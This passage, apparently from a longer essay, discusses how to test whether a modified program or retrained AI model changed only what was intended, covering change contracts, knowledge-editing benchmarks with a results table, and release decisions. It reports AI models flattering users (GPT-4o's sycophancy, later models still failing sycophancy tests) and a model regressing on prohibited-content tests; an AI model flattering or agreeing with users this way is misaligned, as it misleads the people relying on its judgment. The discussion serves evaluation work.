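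The team would learn more from rule (c) if it measured accuracy separately inside and outside the declared change. Inside it, the predecessor got 50 of 550 inputs right (9%) and the candidate got 500 right (91%). Outside it, accuracy fell from 8,950 of 9,450 (94.7%) to 8,700 (92.1%). A margin of one percentage point, applied to each area, would therefore block the candidate even though its total score rose.

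The separate figures also suggest a better option than accepting or rejecting the candidate outright. If software can recognise the inputs that the repair concerns, the team can send those to the new version and all others to the old one. The combined system would get 500 + 8,950 = 9,450 inputs right, or 94.5%, which is better than either version alone. Recognising file names with an apostrophe would be easy. Many requests to a language model would need another model to sort them, and that model would also make mistakes.

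### Saying that nothing else should change

To apply rule (d), the engineers have to write down both what will change and what will stay the same. Computer scientists have found the second part surprisingly hard. Suppose the specification for a file-renaming procedure requires only that the file have its new name at the end. A procedure that renamed the file and deleted every other file in the folder would meet it.

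The writer could add that the other files still exist, that their contents and the user's permissions are unchanged, and so on. But with 20 procedures and 50 properties that each might affect, this could take close to 1,000 statements, and every new property could require 20 more. In *"And nothing else"* (1993, longer version 1995), Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter attributed such long, inflexible specifications to the usual notation, which had no way to express that a procedure changes only what its specification lists.

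They connected this gap with the frame problem, which artificial intelligence researchers had encountered about twenty years earlier. A program that plans actions needs to know what each action leaves unchanged, but listing everything is impractical. In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed assuming by default that a fact remains true after an action unless there is reason to conclude otherwise. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, recounts that people distrusted this idea for years, until progress in logic programming and automated solvers made it the basis of useful applications.

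Software change contracts apply a similar default to two versions of a program. In *Software Change Contracts*, Qi, Yi and Roychoudhury present a language in which a Java programmer states the intended effect of a modification, and a tool that checks the modified program against that statement as it runs. Yi, Qi and colleagues explain in *Expressing and Checking Intended Changes via Software Change Contracts* that the programmer doesn't have to describe features that stay the same.

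The notation uses the past tense for the old version and the present tense for the new one. Yi's *Change Contract Tutorial* combines words such as "signaled" and "ensures" to express common kinds of change. For example, a contract might cover inputs on which the old version signaled an error and state what the new version does instead. For the parser, the engineers could write that whenever a file name contains an apostrophe, the new version returns the whole name. This is precise enough for a program to check and much shorter than a full specification.

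A tester who assumes that nothing else changes must still decide what follows from the declared change. Once the parser keeps apostrophes, the agent's confirmation message will name a different file, its log will contain a longer entry, and the backup program may stop working. Nobody declared these changes, but the first two are consequences of the repair. A rule that forbids them raises false alarms, yet if the rule allows "whatever follows from the change", somebody has to work out what follows, and may excuse a real fault as a consequence. Researchers call the difficulty of working out what follows from a change the ramification problem.

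Declarations for a retrained model are also hard to word. Even a declaration as specific as "Ask before deleting more than ten files" leaves it unclear whether the agent must ask before moving files to the recycle bin, or when a user has asked it to stop requesting confirmation. The model will encounter thousands of such cases, and the engineers can't settle them all in advance.

### Editing one fact in a language model

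Experiments on fact editing show how difficult it is to change one thing and what follows from it without changing anything else. An editing method adjusts a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers usually measure whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does when they reword the question, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls these measures efficacy, generalization and specificity.

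A model could do well on all three and still contradict itself. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of editing a model to change who it names as the singer Prince's sibling. A successful edit should also change the model's answer about the sibling's profession, but not its answer about Prince's mother.

*SUIT* (2025) reports tests of three editing methods, including its own, on 100 edits of facts about well-known subjects. The examples in the table apply the test's categories to Prince, and the figures show how often the edited model answered correctly.

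| Question after the edit | Should the answer change? | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name)? | Yes | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Who is the new sibling's own sibling? | Yes | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
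| Who are Prince's other siblings? | No | 7.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Who is Prince's mother? | No | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

Models edited with the two better methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT, correctly answered only about a quarter or less of the questions about the edit's logical consequences, and none of the questions that referred to Prince through his record company. They also got 40% to 50% of the other facts about the subject wrong, although some of these errors may predate the edit. With only 100 edits, the differences between the two methods are too small to interpret.

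The last two rows show that a team's conclusion depends heavily on which unchanged behaviour it tests. If it asked only about other valid answers, such as Prince's other siblings, it would conclude that both methods left everything else intact, but if it asked about his mother, it would conclude the opposite.

Success on the questions whose answers should change can also be misleading. *PropMEND* (2025) found that in 31.9% of such questions, the right answer appears word for word in the edited fact. A model can get these right by repeating the new name from that fact, without connecting it to anything else.

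These tests come from RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits them with the first systematic way of testing both the changes that should follow from an edit and those that shouldn't. It also describes a later proposal by Wang and colleagues that facts with similar embeddings are the most likely to change in unwanted ways. If so, a tester can't work out where to look from logic alone. The experiment by Pope and colleagues, in which an edit made a model drift from Tirana into Albanian politics, seems to fit this pattern.

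A literal version of rule (d) would reject a good edit. If the engineers declared only the new sibling, the correct new answer about the sibling's profession would count as an unintended change, while a model that learned the new name as an isolated phrase would pass. The engineers therefore need to list the answers that must change as well as those that must not.

But even the boundary in the Prince example is debatable. Siblings normally share at least one parent, so if the edit makes Prince the brother of someone with a different mother, either the two share only a father or a fact about one of their mothers has to change. The benchmark requires Prince's mother to stay the same, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't follow from the edited fact. Test writers can at least use known rules to work out the consequences of an edit about families, but no comparable rules exist for an edit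 that makes an agent "more careful with files".

### Remedies and their own costs

One remedy is to protect only the predecessor's successes and let its mistakes change. In the example of 10,000 inputs, this would preserve all 500 fixes, but somebody would have to judge up to 900 changed answers. It can also prevent fewer regressions, as focal distillation did when the new network imitated only its predecessor's right answers. And people may disagree about what counts as a success. Some users would have protected GPT-4o's warm agreement, while OpenAI was training the model's successor to show less of it.

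A team can instead add an absolute requirement, such as a limit on sycophantic replies, that applies whatever the predecessor did. *FIGS* shows why a comparison alone may be too lenient. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-6 Astra failed half as many sycophancy tests as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed 27%. Kirgis and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o but remained sycophantic and rarely challenged the user.

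An absolute requirement can keep the worse of two systems in use. If OpenAI had required a sycophancy score below 0.03 before releasing GPT-5, it would have blocked a model that scored 0.052 and kept one that scored 0.145. To avoid this, a team has to apply the same limit to the predecessor and withdraw it if it fails, or allow a candidate that misses the limit but is clearly closer to it than the predecessor is.

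Absolute scores also depend more on the person or model grading than comparisons between two systems do. The two human graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues agreed only moderately on individual behaviours, with a correlation of 0.41. A strict grader and a lenient one might both rate GPT-5 above GPT-4o but disagree about whether GPT-5 met a fixed limit.

Comparing both versions with a second, independent reference can expose flaws they share. According to a report in LibreOffice's bug tracker, dates before 1 March 1900 differ between Excel and LibreOffice Calc, so comparing the two programs reveals an error that comparing two versions of Excel would miss. Similarly, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed flattery because Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised.

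The extra reference gives reviewers more differences to check. Suppose an independent model disagrees with 200 of the 400 shared errors in the example and with 435 of the 8,700 answers that both versions got right. Reviewers would have to read 635 answers to find 200 flaws, and the other 200 would remain hidden because the independent model made the same mistakes. These numbers are invented, but Kim and colleagues' findings on shared errors make a substantial overlap likely. Reviewers must also decide whether to repair each flaw they find, as the Excel case shows.

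People who review the differences can weigh factors that a rule leaves out, such as severity. OpenAI found that the main GPT-5 model was significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories of its prohibited-content tests. In one of these, sexual exploitation, researchers read the outputs and judged that they broke the company's policy but were of low severity. OpenAI released the model and promised further improvements. A rule that allowed no significant loss on any measure would have blocked the release.

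But review takes time, and reviewers can excuse differences too readily. At two minutes each, 900 changed answers would take 30 hours. A good declaration would let reviewers start with the 350 outside it, which would take under 12 hours. They would still need to check at least a sample of the rest to find the 50 regressions among them. They should also finalize the declaration before they see the differences, because otherwise they can reword it to cover whatever the modification did.

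If people object to a change because they depend on the old version, the team can keep that version available for a while instead of making the new one imitate it. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how OpenAI offers organisations some older models for a limited period while they adapt their work to the new ones. The team can then decide whether to release the candidate separately from when to retire its predecessor, two decisions that OpenAI made together in August 2025.

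Keeping the old model in use also keeps its flaws in use. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This resembles sending only the affected inputs to the new version. It may have protected some people in distress, but it also removed some of the behaviour that others had asked to keep. Wu classified 4,540 posts, about 8% of those clear enough to analyse, as mainly about OpenAI's changes to the model's routing, settings or safety mechanisms.

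Retiring the old version also makes testing harder. Wu notes that OpenAI removed developers' access to the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o in February 2026 and has not offered a fixed snapshot of it. The newest snapshot dates from November 2024, before the updates that made the model sycophantic and the later versions that people campaigned to keep. Outside researchers can no longer compare those later versions with a new model to find out what the protesters lost.
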